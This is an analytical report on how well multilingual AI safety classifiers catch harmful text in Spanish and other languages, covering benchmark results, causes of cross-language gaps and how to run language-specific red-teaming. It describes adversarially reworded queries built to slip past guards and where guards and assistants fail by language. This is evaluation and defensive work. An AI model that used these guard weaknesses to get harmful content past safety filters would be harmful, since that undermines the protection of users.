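RTP-LX covers 28 languages and derives from RealToxicityPrompts, an English collection made to test whether language models produce toxic text. The harmful items in RTP-LX are toxic language, not calmly worded requests for dangerous instructions.

Bai and colleagues ran a similar group of guards on prompts from both collections and reported precision and recall for all languages combined. The percentages below are theirs, except the false positive rates and the last row, which are calculated from their figures.

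| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: precision | Recall | RTP-LX: precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 58% | 95% | 29% | 4% | 45 |
| WildGuard | 96% | 64% | 97% | 39% | 3% | 55 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 95% | 75% | 98% | 35% | 3% | 52 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 89% | 87% | 90% | 83% | 29% | 86 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 90% | 87% | 95% | 77% | 13% | 85 |
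| SingGuard-8B | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% | 19% | 89 |
| Granite Guardian | 80% | 79% | 83% | 93% | 61% | 88 |
| Flagging everything | 43% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 86 |

Llama Guard 3 misses 42% of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 71% of those in RTP-LX, though about 95% of its flags are right on both tests. That second measure, precision, doesn't count missed prompts, so a guard can keep it high by flagging only the most blatant cases. General-purpose models asked to act as guards can have the same weakness. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a precision of 97% on RTP-LX but caught only 45% of the harmful prompts.

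The false positive rates take one extra step. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful items, $A$ the accuracy, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, then misses make up $\pi(1-R)$ of all items and false alarms make up $\pi R(1-P)/P$. Together they are all the errors:

$$1 - A = \pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 0.457 on RTP-LX, so $0.543 = 0.720\,\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, about 75%. The false positive rate is the false alarms divided by the harmless share, $1-\pi$.

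With that many harmful items, a guard that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 86, which is about what Qwen3Guard gets in strict mode and more than YuFeng-XGuard gets. So guards that flag a lot score well on RTP-LX, and false alarms barely lower their F1. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, has one of the best F1 scores in the table even though it flags 61% of the harmless prompts. On the RTP-LX responses, about 95% of which are harmful, its F1 of 97.3 was the highest of any model that Bai and colleagues tested. Flagging every response would score about the same, and Granite Guardian's recall of 99.99% suggests that it flagged nearly all of them.

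The two modes of Qwen3Guard are the most informative comparison, because they are the same model with the line drawn in different places. Lin and colleagues give the F1 of both modes on RTP-LX prompts by language:

| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Arabic | Languages not named, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 76.0 | 76.6 | 53.0 | 42.7 | 43.8 |
| Strict | 86.1 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 88.7 | 83.6 |

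Arabic is 33 points behind English in loose mode but slightly ahead in strict mode. The model apparently flagged most of the toxic Arabic prompts, but labeled them controversial where it more often labeled the English ones unsafe. This looks like a threshold problem, which an operator could fix without retraining.

But strict mode also raises the false positive rate on RTP-LX from 3% to 29% across all languages, based on figures from Bai and colleagues. Operators would probably do better to set a separate threshold for each language than to use strict mode everywhere.

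The table does not show that Qwen3Guard handles Spanish better than English. Seven of the 16 guards scored higher in Spanish than in English on RTP-LX, but a guard can raise its F1 on this test just by flagging Spanish prompts more readily. The share of toxic prompts could also differ between the two languages.

### Rules drawn from local regulation

Both collections begin with English material. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tried to avoid this by starting from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages. A language model extracted rules from each document, and models then wrote items in that language, some that break a rule and some that don't. The dataset has 51,000 items in 13 language settings, 20,000 of them set aside for testing.

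The items vary in difficulty. Seed queries are plain requests that break a rule. Refined queries hide the same intent in professional or bureaucratic language and add local context, and some also have text added to get past a guard. The rest are responses, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately placed close to the line between safe and unsafe. Five models labelled every item, and an item stayed in only if at least four agreed.

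The Spanish rules come only from the EU AI Act. There are about 40 of them, on matters such as human oversight, conformity assessment, record-keeping, incident reporting and biometric surveillance. A harmful Spanish query might therefore be a request for help skipping a required check on an AI system. This is very different from hate speech or self-harm, and none of the rules draw on Latin America.

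Existing guards did very badly. Recall over all 13 settings was:

| Guard | Seed queries | Refined queries | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% |
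| BabelGuard-7B, given the rule | 99% | 97% | 49% |

BabelGuard is Zhao and colleagues' own guard, and they trained it on queries built from the same rules and templates, so its high scores are no surprise. A better comparison is between gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the relevant rule in front of it, and the guards that had to rely on their built-in categories. Omni-moderation has no category for skipping a conformity assessment, so a recall near zero may just mean that it was applying OpenAI's policy. (Recall can mislead here too. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the harmful responses, but it also flagged 45% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing.)

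An experiment with BabelGuard supports the idea that unfamiliar rules are much of the problem. Zhao and colleagues held back 10% of the rules from an early version of the model, then tested it on items about those rules. The model caught 56% of the harmful refined queries without the relevant rule in its input and 72% with it. Including the rule also lowered the false positive rate from 6% to 4%.

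BabelGuard-7B's scores by language suggest the same thing. Its F1 on seed queries was 96 in English and 95 in Spanish. On refined queries it was 92 and 89, and on responses 66 and 68. No language fell far behind the others on any of the three. Once a guard has learned the rules, the language seems to make little difference, at least among the large languages in this test. Zhao and colleagues don't break down the other guards' results by language, so it's unclear whether Llama Guard 3 misses more Spanish items than English ones.

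The labels are also somewhat noisy. When native speakers judged a sample of the Spanish items, they agreed with the label on 85% of seed queries, 82% of refined queries and 73% of responses. With agreement that low on responses, an F1 of 68 on Spanish responses would be hard to interpret even if the test had no other flaws.

### Why the order of the guards changes

A classifier's score on one of these tests doesn't predict its score on another very well, and language is only part of the reason. In Lin and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3's F1 falls from 76.8 on PolyGuardPrompts to 54.9 on RTP-LX in English, and from 70.9 to 49.1 in Spanish. The drop is about 22 points in both languages, so it must come mostly from the change of subject. A classifier built to catch requests for dangerous help may not treat a vulgar sentence as a violation.

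Guards also tend to do better on harms that resemble their training data. Translated English harms do so for many guards, because their developers also translated English safety data. Lin and colleagues did this for YuFeng-XGuard, and Bai and colleagues attribute that guard's strong result on PolyGuardPrompts to its training distribution. PolyGuard presumably does better on PolyGuardPrompts because both come from the same project.

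Zhao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. They trained one version of BabelGuard-7B on BabelSafe alone and another on BabelSafe plus 25,000 items each from PolyGuard's and Nvidia's training sets. On Nvidia's own test set, the extra data raised F1 from 87 to 92 for queries and from 80 to 92 for responses. Scores changed by 2 points or less on the other tests, including PolyGuardPrompts, where the model was already doing well on prompts.

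BabelSafe differs from the usual training data both in its rules and in its items, which are not translations. Its results fit the view that guards do worse on locally written harms but can't establish it, because the different rules could also explain them. A cleaner test would compare translated Spanish examples of familiar harms, such as threats and insults, with examples that people in Santiago or Bogotá wrote.

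The newest comparison also has no overall winner. *PGuard* (2026), published by Alibaba in November, describes a guard that reads the assistant's internal activations as it writes, which saves running a separate model. The leaders by F1 over all languages were:

- On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B for prompts (86.9) and YuFeng-XGuard-8B for responses (79.3). The best versions of PGuard scored 83.5 and 76.6.
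- On RTP-LX responses, a version of PGuard (89.8). On RTP-LX prompts its best score was 84.7, below Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B at 87.7.

PolyGuard dates from 2025 but still came first on translated prompts in late 2026. This suggests that progress on this test has slowed, or that the remaining errors are largely disputed labels and poor translations.

Scores for the same guard also vary between papers. On PolyGuardPrompts, they mostly differ by a few points. On RTP-LX prompts, Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 79.5 for PolyGuard, while Zhao and colleagues report 96 for what appears to be the same model. On RTP-LX responses, Qwen3Guard's loose mode scores 8 points higher than its strict mode in Lin and colleagues' results, but 6 points lower in Bai and colleagues' results. The teams probably set different thresholds for what counts as toxic, or used different subsets of the languages. Comparisons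 between guards are only safe within one team's results.

### Spanish, and languages with less text

For Spanish, the better open guards lose about 1 to 3 points of F1 on translated harmful text. That gap is small, but it could still mean nearly 50% more misses. There is much less evidence on harmful text originally written by Spanish speakers. None of the comparisons above gives recall and false positive rates for Spanish separately or breaks Spanish down by country, so regional weak spots wouldn't show up.

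They also provide little information about commercial services, though Zhao and colleagues ran omni-moderation on PolyGuardPrompts. It got an F1 of 62 on prompts across all languages, against 73 for Llama Guard 3 and 85 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Part of that shortfall may again come from a difference in policy. There is no separate figure for Spanish, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's report of strong Spanish results on its internal test.

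Messages that mix languages seem to be harder to classify than messages in any one widely used language. Zhao and colleagues also used 315 red-teaming prompts that switch between languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's F1 was 56 on these prompts, compared with 85 on PolyGuardPrompts. The gap was smaller for PolyGuard-Qwen, which scored 81 compared with 89. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differ in more than their mix of languages, but it is a reason to include mixed Spanish and English in a test if users write that way.

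Gaps seem to be wider for languages with less text. On RTP-LX prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 85.6 in English and 71.4 on the pooled languages, and PolyGuard scored 87.5 and 76.6. Among the ten languages that Lin and colleagues report separately, gpt-oss-safeguard, PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard (in strict mode) all scored lowest in Indonesian. Lin and colleagues had noticed in early tests that guards were weaker on Austronesian languages such as Indonesian, and had added translated training data in 25 languages, including Indonesian. Their model still scored 79.1 in Indonesian, compared with 87.7 in English.

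Older guard models can fail almost completely outside English. WildGuard's F1 on Arabic prompts in RTP-LX was 20.5. If its precision in Arabic was near its overall 97%, it caught only about 11% of the toxic prompts. Arabic has a great deal of digital text, so the problem is a lack of safety training in the language.

Indonesian, in the middle of Joshi and colleagues' ranking, is the lowest-ranked language with its own score in any of these comparisons. Lower-ranked languages are either missing or included only in a pooled average, where high scores in a few languages can hide a very low score in another. An operator whose users write in Lao or Zulu would therefore have to measure how much a guard misses in those languages.

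## Why the gap between languages persists

The usual explanation for these gaps is a lack of data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a US digital-rights group, calls Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua "low resource" because there is too little training data to build accurate models for them.

A shortage of digital text is clearly part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe a test of 13 filters in Singapore. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails got an F1 of 66.5 out of 100 on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.06 on Chinese. Few languages have more digital text than Chinese, so the likelier explanation is that nobody had prepared the filter for it.

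Other proposed causes are incomplete transfer from English, bad translations, local slang, a shortage of qualified annotators and a lack of investment. These causes overlap, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Few labels outside English

Much of the public safety data in other languages began as English text. Mustafa and Wu note that machine translation produced 77% of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples. DuoGuard, another guard, claims support for 29 languages but started from data that was 81.4% English.

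Safety research also favors English. At the conferences and workshops they surveyed, Yong and colleagues found 118 English-only safety papers from 2024 and 35 that covered any other language. They also looked at 24 leading language models with published system reports. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

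The languages with the most labels don't always get the best results, even though more labels should help, as OpenAI's production labels did for its rare categories in 2022. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested public hate-speech classifiers on 540,000 tweets, all from a single day in September 2022 and labelled by trained native speakers. The classifiers did worse in English than in several other European languages.

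Mustafa and Wu give a more extreme case, a shared task on hate speech in four languages. The best system for Bodo, a language of north-east India with very little digital text, got an F1 of 0.85, and the best one for English got 0.81. The Bodo annotators agreed with one another much more often than the English ones, and the Bodo items were easier. This suggests that clean labels can partly make up for a shortage of them, but it doesn't show that the number of labels is unimportant, because each language had its own test items.

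### An illustration of the selection effect

Using classifier scores to choose which items to label can keep labels scarce in a language even when users write a lot in it. The numbers here are invented to illustrate this.

A company samples 500,000 items from its traffic. Of these, 475,000 are English and 25,000 (5%) are Spanish, and 0.2% of each language is harmful. The sample therefore contains 950 harmful English items and 50 harmful Spanish ones, a ratio of 19 to 1.

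The company sends labellers only the items that the current classifier scores above a threshold. These include 90% of the harmful English items but only 30% of the harmful Spanish ones. Labellers therefore see 855 harmful English items and 15 harmful Spanish ones, a ratio of 57 to 1. This is three times the ratio in the traffic, because the classifier is weaker in Spanish.

The gap is also hard to see in labellers' findings, which suggest that 0.18% of English traffic is harmful but only 0.06% of Spanish traffic. A manager might conclude from this that Spanish needs less attention.

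The company can change how many items it draws from each language, where it sets the threshold, or both:

| How the company chooses items | Harmful English items labelled | Harmful Spanish items labelled | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample follows traffic, one threshold | 855 | 15 | 57 to 1 |
| Sample follows traffic, Spanish threshold low enough to catch 90% | 855 | 45 | 19 to 1 |
| 250,000 items from each language, one threshold | 450 | 150 | 3 to 1 |
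| 250,000 from each, lower Spanish threshold | 450 | 450 | 1 to 1 |

Sampling by language makes the bigger difference here, and a large service can do it, since 5 million items of traffic would contain 250,000 in Spanish. It still leaves a ratio of 3 to 1 because the classifier still scores most harmful Spanish items too low.

Lowering the Spanish threshold fixes that but takes more labelling time. If the lower threshold sends labellers another 3% of the harmless Spanish items, they would read about 750 more harmless items in the original sample to find 30 more harmful ones, or 25 for each. If they read Spanish traffic at random, they would need to read about 500 items to find one harmful item.

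OpenAI's square-root weighting would also help a small language if items were grouped by language. But it only rebalances items already in the pool, and 35 of the 50 harmful Spanish items were never selected for it by score.

The gap needn't widen with every round of retraining. The 855th harmful English example probably improves the classifier less than the 16th Spanish one would, and some of the benefit of English labels carries over to Spanish. The effect is more likely to slow the classifier's improvement in Spanish than to make it worse. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to measure this effect in a real service. OpenAI reported that 5% of its training samples were non-English, but not how many of those were harmful or how they were chosen.

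### What carries over from English

Multilingual language models tend to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language. A classifier built on such a model can apply some of what it learned from English labels to Spanish text. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it works much better for some languages than for others.

Sabadin and colleagues tested in eleven languages whether guards score implicitly hateful cases above harmless look-alikes. In nine languages, including Spanish, the average score rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, close to chance. PolyGuard did no better in those two languages, even though its developers had trained it on both. Native speakers had little trouble with the same cases. So a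 stronger base model doesn't necessarily help the languages that are furthest behind.

PolyGuard scored 0.82 in Spanish, 11 points below native-speaking annotators, and 0.87 in English, 12 points below. The English test kept only cases on which most annotators agreed, so the annotators' score there is somewhat high. Most of PolyGuard's trouble with Spanish on this test therefore seems to come from difficulty with implicit hate in general, and more Spanish data alone might not fix it.

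Another way to test transfer is to translate the text into English before classifying it. If transfer were complete, translating first would not improve detection. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared the two approaches on toxic text that people had written in 17 languages. Translating first did better than classifying the original in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier had no training data from the same source as the test, but in only three of seven languages when it had such data.

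Transfer between languages was incomplete, and matching labels in the original language usually helped more than translating into English. The classifiers were older and smaller than today's guard models, though, so the difference may be smaller now. Translation also helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems.

Part of the gap may come from how models split words. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 AI experts who worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Most were academics, and a few worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Several blamed tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces before a model processes it. Common tokenizers choose the pieces by frequency, which works well for English. But Quechua builds long words from many meaningful parts, as in *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely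 speak", and a frequency-based tokenizer can cut these words in the wrong places.

A Quechua linguist told the researchers that a tokenizer based on the language's grammar had significantly improved results. The interviewees also described errors in stemming, which reduces words to their roots. In Tamil, stemming can turn a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", so the classifier misses it. Guard models don't normally use stemming, which belongs mostly to older systems, but they do use tokenizers. No interviewee gave figures for how much of the gap tokenizers cause.

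### Separating the causes in model refusals

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these causes, but it covers assistants' refusals, not moderation classifiers. Assistants and filters both have to recognise harm in the user's language, so the results are relevant to filters, though only indirectly.

One study used 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, including Italian, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese, but not Spanish. It tested 16 models from five companies, most at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and two human evaluators agreed with its judgments on 93% and 97% of a sample.

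A raw failure rate can't show whether a model is generally unsafe, a language is generally difficult or one prompt has gone wrong in one language. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing, where statisticians have to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

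In words, a safe response is likely when the model's safety exceeds the difficulty of the prompt.

- The model's safety is its general level, $\theta_j$, plus an adjustment for how it does in that language, $\delta_{jL}$.
- The difficulty is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\beta_i$, plus the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts, $\gamma_L$, plus the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, $\tau_{iL}$.
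- The multiplier $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero for English. With the average multiplier of 2.72, a model whose safety exceeds the difficulty by 1 responds safely 94% of the time. If the same prompt has a $\tau$ of 1 in Swahili and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 50%.

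The prompt-specific gap, $\tau$, is what remains after accounting for the model, the prompt and the language, so it can locate a problem but not explain it. Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts for which this gap was larger than the general effect of the language. They made up 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

They also report that the largest gaps involved physical harms, such as theft and weapons, more than abstract ones, such as discrimination. This fits earlier work in which models' internal representations of physical concepts matched less well across languages. But the theft result depends heavily on one prompt about hot-wiring a car. Among the 100 largest gaps, 18 involved theft, and their $\tau$ averaged 4.0. At least eight of those were the car prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the average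 falls to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. Weapons still averaged 2.7, so there may be a real difference, but it is smaller than it first appears.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language, including all 16 Grok configurations. Across those 16, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts probably doesn't explain Grok's lower rate in Bengali, because the researchers found such failures in only 2.2% of the responses they checked, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

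Most of the 22 are the same few models at different settings. When Zhang and colleagues kept one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16. They don't know why. The prompts were originally written in English and may work better in it. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern appeared again in a second dataset, but the prompts in that dataset's other languages were also translations.

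At least in these models, refusals are therefore not always less safe in languages with fewer resources. Still, GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, and the models' responses to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages. No one has published a similar breakdown for filters, and an assistant that refuses reliably in Javanese could still be paired with a filter that misses most harmful Javanese text.

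### Translation errors

The correlation between translation quality and the prompt-specific gap was about −0.10, so translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found notable problems in only 11%, too few for translation quality to explain much of the overall variation. Quality mattered more in the extreme cases. The Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt asked how to heat a car, and the Chinese version of a prompt about drugging someone's drink asked how to secretly drink it. An answer to either might be harmless, so some apparent safety failures may be mistakes in the test.

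Raw machine translation can contain many errors. Mustafa and Wu describe a project that found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Rewriting by a language model and then by people cut these rates to 12% and 3%. In another project, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and softened other passages.

Even at 1%, such errors matter for a filter because it learns from the translations. If "heat a car" enters the training data with the label "theft", the filter learns to associate heating a car with theft. Teams that translate safety data therefore need to remove mistranslations.

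A translation can be accurate and still change how people judge a text. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers who read Mandarin posts in translation judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 prompts with perfect translations but very large gaps between languages. For 12 of the prompts, the speakers found that a concept was foreign to the culture or that the request sounded less threatening in it. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

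### Harms and slang that exist only locally

Some harmful language has no English original to translate. Shahid and colleagues heard from a researcher in Tanzania that *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", was common in incitement around Kenya's 2007–08 election. By the 2022 election, people were spreading hatred with phrases from a popular song instead, so a classifier trained on the older posts would have learned outdated terms. In India, "shuttlecock" can be an insult to Muslim women who wear a burka, although the word is harmless in most English training data.

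More data would help with words like these, provided that somebody collected it recently and in the right place. But sometimes the policy itself is the problem. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark with seven locally specific categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. None of them appears in Llama Guard's categories. A million more Indonesian labels under those categories would not teach a filter to recognise a harm that the policy leaves out. (Some local categories may also restrict legitimate political speech, so an operator shouldn't adopt them automatically.)

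It is hard to say how much of the measured gap comes from local harms. In one comparison that Mustafa and Wu cite, prompts built around Chinese values drew unsafe responses from ChatGPT 53% of the time, while two other Chinese-language tests did so 1.6% and 3.1% of the time. But the prompts in the first test were also more adversarial, which could account for much of the difference.

In the Singapore test, WildGuard got an F1 of 79 on Singlish and 2 on Tamil. People in the same city use both, often on the same platforms, so WildGuard's English training is a more likely explanation for this gap than differences in local harms.

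The local problem is probably narrower for Spanish, so a few hundred well-chosen labels from one country could plausibly make a noticeable difference, though none of these studies tested that.

### Finding people who can label

The quality of labels depends on the people who write them, and fluency in the language isn't always enough. An industry practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Poor language-identification software contributes to this by sending posts to the wrong people. Another interviewee recalled that one social media company had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, for a region with many dialects and several separate uprisings.

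Annotators' life experience can also affect their labels. A team working on Tamil asked feminist activists and survivors of harassment to help label comments. These annotators recognised "you are my sweetheart", sent to a stranger, as part of a pattern of harassment. The researchers expected that the mostly male gig workers that companies hire would have marked it harmless.

Even trained native speakers can disagree a lot about how to label Spanish tweets. In the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Spanish scored 0.36, the lowest of eight languages, while Turkish scored 0.65. Spanish annotators also agreed least about which hateful tweets were violent.

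The gap may persist partly because datasets mix countries within a language. The researchers tried to recruit annotators from different national or regional backgrounds for each language. Agreement was 0.42 on English tweets from anywhere, but when both the tweets and the annotators came from one country, it was 0.51 for Kenya, 0.53 for Nigeria, 0.63 for India and 0.64 for the United States. Nobody ran the same comparison for Mexico, Argentina or Spain. If the pattern holds there, taking a majority vote among annotators from three Spanish-speaking countries could erase the regional meanings that the classifier needs to learn.

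Good annotation is also expensive and slow. According to Mustafa and Wu, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions. RTP-LX reports paying professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts. A Quechua researcher told Shahid and colleagues that volunteers were willing to help but that labelling took months. These are real obstacles for a university team, but a large AI company can easily afford to label a few thousand items in a widely spoken language. If it lacks annotators for such a language, that is largely because it has chosen other priorities.

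### Words and behaviour

Sabadin and colleagues argue that all these causes worsen a deeper problem. They say filters classify messages mostly by their words, while the harm lies in what the sender uses them to do. Pressuring someone for money or isolating a child from their parents is recognisable in any language, but the words used to do it vary.

The message "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, and innocent if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. A filter that receives only the message can't tell the two cases apart in English or in Spanish.

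The argument would explain why false alarms and misses can both occur in the same language. The clearest case is a simple keyword list that the researchers tested. Adding words to such a list catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. In English, where the list had many words, it flagged 53% of the harmless look-alikes and missed 61% of the implicit hate. In Arabic, where it had few, it flagged 4% and missed 100%. In Spanish, it flagged 37% and missed 63%.

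Earlier research found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Biased labels can explain this difference but a shortage of English data can't, which gives some support to the view that biased labels also contribute to the gap between languages.

Sabadin and colleagues show that existing guards are worse than native speakers at telling hateful messages from messages that only look hateful. They don't show that a filter designed to recognise behaviour would do better or treat languages more equally, because suitable tests for grooming, coercion and scams don't exist yet. Such a filter would still have to understand the language, and it would need to read more of people's private conversations. Sabadin and colleagues all disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops filters of this kind.

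### Investment and access to data

Companies have the least reason to improve moderation in languages whose speakers bring in little money. A former Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the company's safety team had put the US first because most of Meta's revenue came from Western markets. The researchers also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its budget for fighting misinformation on the US, home to about 10% of its users.

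Limited access to data adds to the imbalance. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted the tools that outside researchers used to collect posts, and TikTok has offered research access only in the US and Europe. A university team in Nairobi may therefore be unable to collect the posts it would need to study hate speech in Kenya. These limits help explain why there is so little public data, but not why the companies' own filters have gaps, since the practitioners in these interviews said they could easily get user data at work.

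Staffing figures are the best evidence on investment. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used reports that EU law requires from platforms. According to The Media Leader, the study found that, relative to the amount of content, X had only 7% as many moderators for Spanish as for English. The figure was also 7% for Arabic, and it was 9% for Portuguese. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of its covered languages proportionately more moderators than English.

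Tonneau and colleagues simulated what X's reported moderation staff could achieve if classifiers ranked tweets and moderators reviewed the top-ranked ones. Users would have seen meaningfully less hate in English, French and German, while Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic "remained effectively unmoderated". Spanish was the third most common language on the platform. The staffing figures come from a European filing made a year after the tweets were posted, so they may omit some moderators who reviewed Latin American posts.

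The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, "not technical limits", but their own cost estimates suggest that both contribute. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. The other seven languages together would have cost about five times as much as English, despite having slightly fewer tweets. Weaker classifiers are probably a large part of the reason, because reviewers have to read more harmless tweets to find each hateful one. The higher cost makes these languages less attractive to invest in.

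Having more moderators for English also didn't clearly improve enforcement. Five months after the tweets appeared, about 20% of the hateful ones were gone, and the researchers found no link between removal and language. They could have detected only fairly large differences, but the result is a reason not to use the number of moderators as a measure of how well users are protected.

Public reporting could give companies a stronger incentive to close the gap, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X did so. YouTube reported near-zero recall for its moderation of user content but gave no breakdown by language, so its figures can't show whether its moderation is less accurate in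 Spanish than in English.

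## Finding unsafe outputs in a particular language and labelling them

An operator who wants a classifier to catch more harmful Spanish text needs examples of what it misses, and selecting items by the classifier's score finds few of them. A red-teaming campaign is an organised search for such failures. The organisers decide what to test, recruit testers and set a format for recording the results.

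### Choosing languages, varieties and subjects

"Spanish" is too broad a target for one testing campaign. *Beyond Binary Classification* distinguishes seven regional groups, including Spain. Combining these with eight policy categories, as in OpenAI's 2022 policy, gives 56 combinations, and 20 attempts at each would take 1,120 conversations. Even if none of the 20 attempts at a combination produced an unsafe output, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Most teams would probably do better to test a few combinations thoroughly, chosen by where their users live and which harms worry them most.

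Deciding which variety a text belongs to also takes some judgement. For videos, *Beyond Binary Classification* relied on intonation and stress, vocabulary, and cultural markers such as Spanglish. Written messages have no intonation and often no local vocabulary, so it is safer to record where each tester comes from.

Results from testing in English are a poor guide to where Spanish failures will be. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 363 English test scenarios into Mexican Spanish. They ran both versions on four models, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies. With text-only prompts in English, raters saw at least mild harm in 55% of cases for Pixtral Large and 31% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the figures were 33% and 36%, making Qwen Omni the worse of the two. The kinds of attack that worked best also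 differed between the languages.

Across all four models, attacks succeeded less often in Spanish (23%) than in English (28%). Testers had designed the scenarios in English, and the translators deliberately didn't adapt them to Mexican culture, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models are safer in Spanish. Testers who started in Spanish might have found failures that no translated scenario would reveal.

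### The bare model or the whole system

Testers can work with anything from an unfinished model to the product the public uses. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of access. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to moderation classifiers.

| What testers use | Main advantage | What it reveals about the classifier |
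| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased model without safety measures | Shows early what the model can do | Nothing directly |
| Unreleased model with some measures, such as refusals | Tests those measures | Usually nothing directly |
| Unreleased model with its filters | Tests filters before users are exposed | Misses, though other enforcement may be absent |
| Released product | Matches what users experience | Misses in service, but only after release |

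In an earlier example, an assistant complies with 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 40% of the resulting outputs. If testers send 1,000 harmful Spanish requests to the assistant without the classifier, they will collect 50 unsafe outputs, 30 of which the classifier would have caught. If they test the assistant and classifier together, they will collect only the 20 that the classifier misses. A team that labelled all 50 would spend most of its effort on outputs that the classifier already catches.

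The team has to test the whole system to find out what the classifier missed in live use. Running the classifier separately on the 50 saved outputs to identify the 20 may give different results, because the live classifier may receive different text, such as part of a long reply, or use a different threshold. The team also has to check the logs to confirm that the classifier scored the text. In some of the failures that testers reported to OpenAI in 2025, the content never triggered moderation.

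Whole-system testing has its own blind spot, because an assistant that refuses a request gives the classifier no unsafe output to catch. A weakness in the classifier could therefore stay hidden until a new version of the assistant refuses less often. For this reason it makes sense to test the parts separately as well, as Appen's *GPT-Red* (2026) recommends. (Appen sells red-teaming services, and Ford and colleagues work there.)

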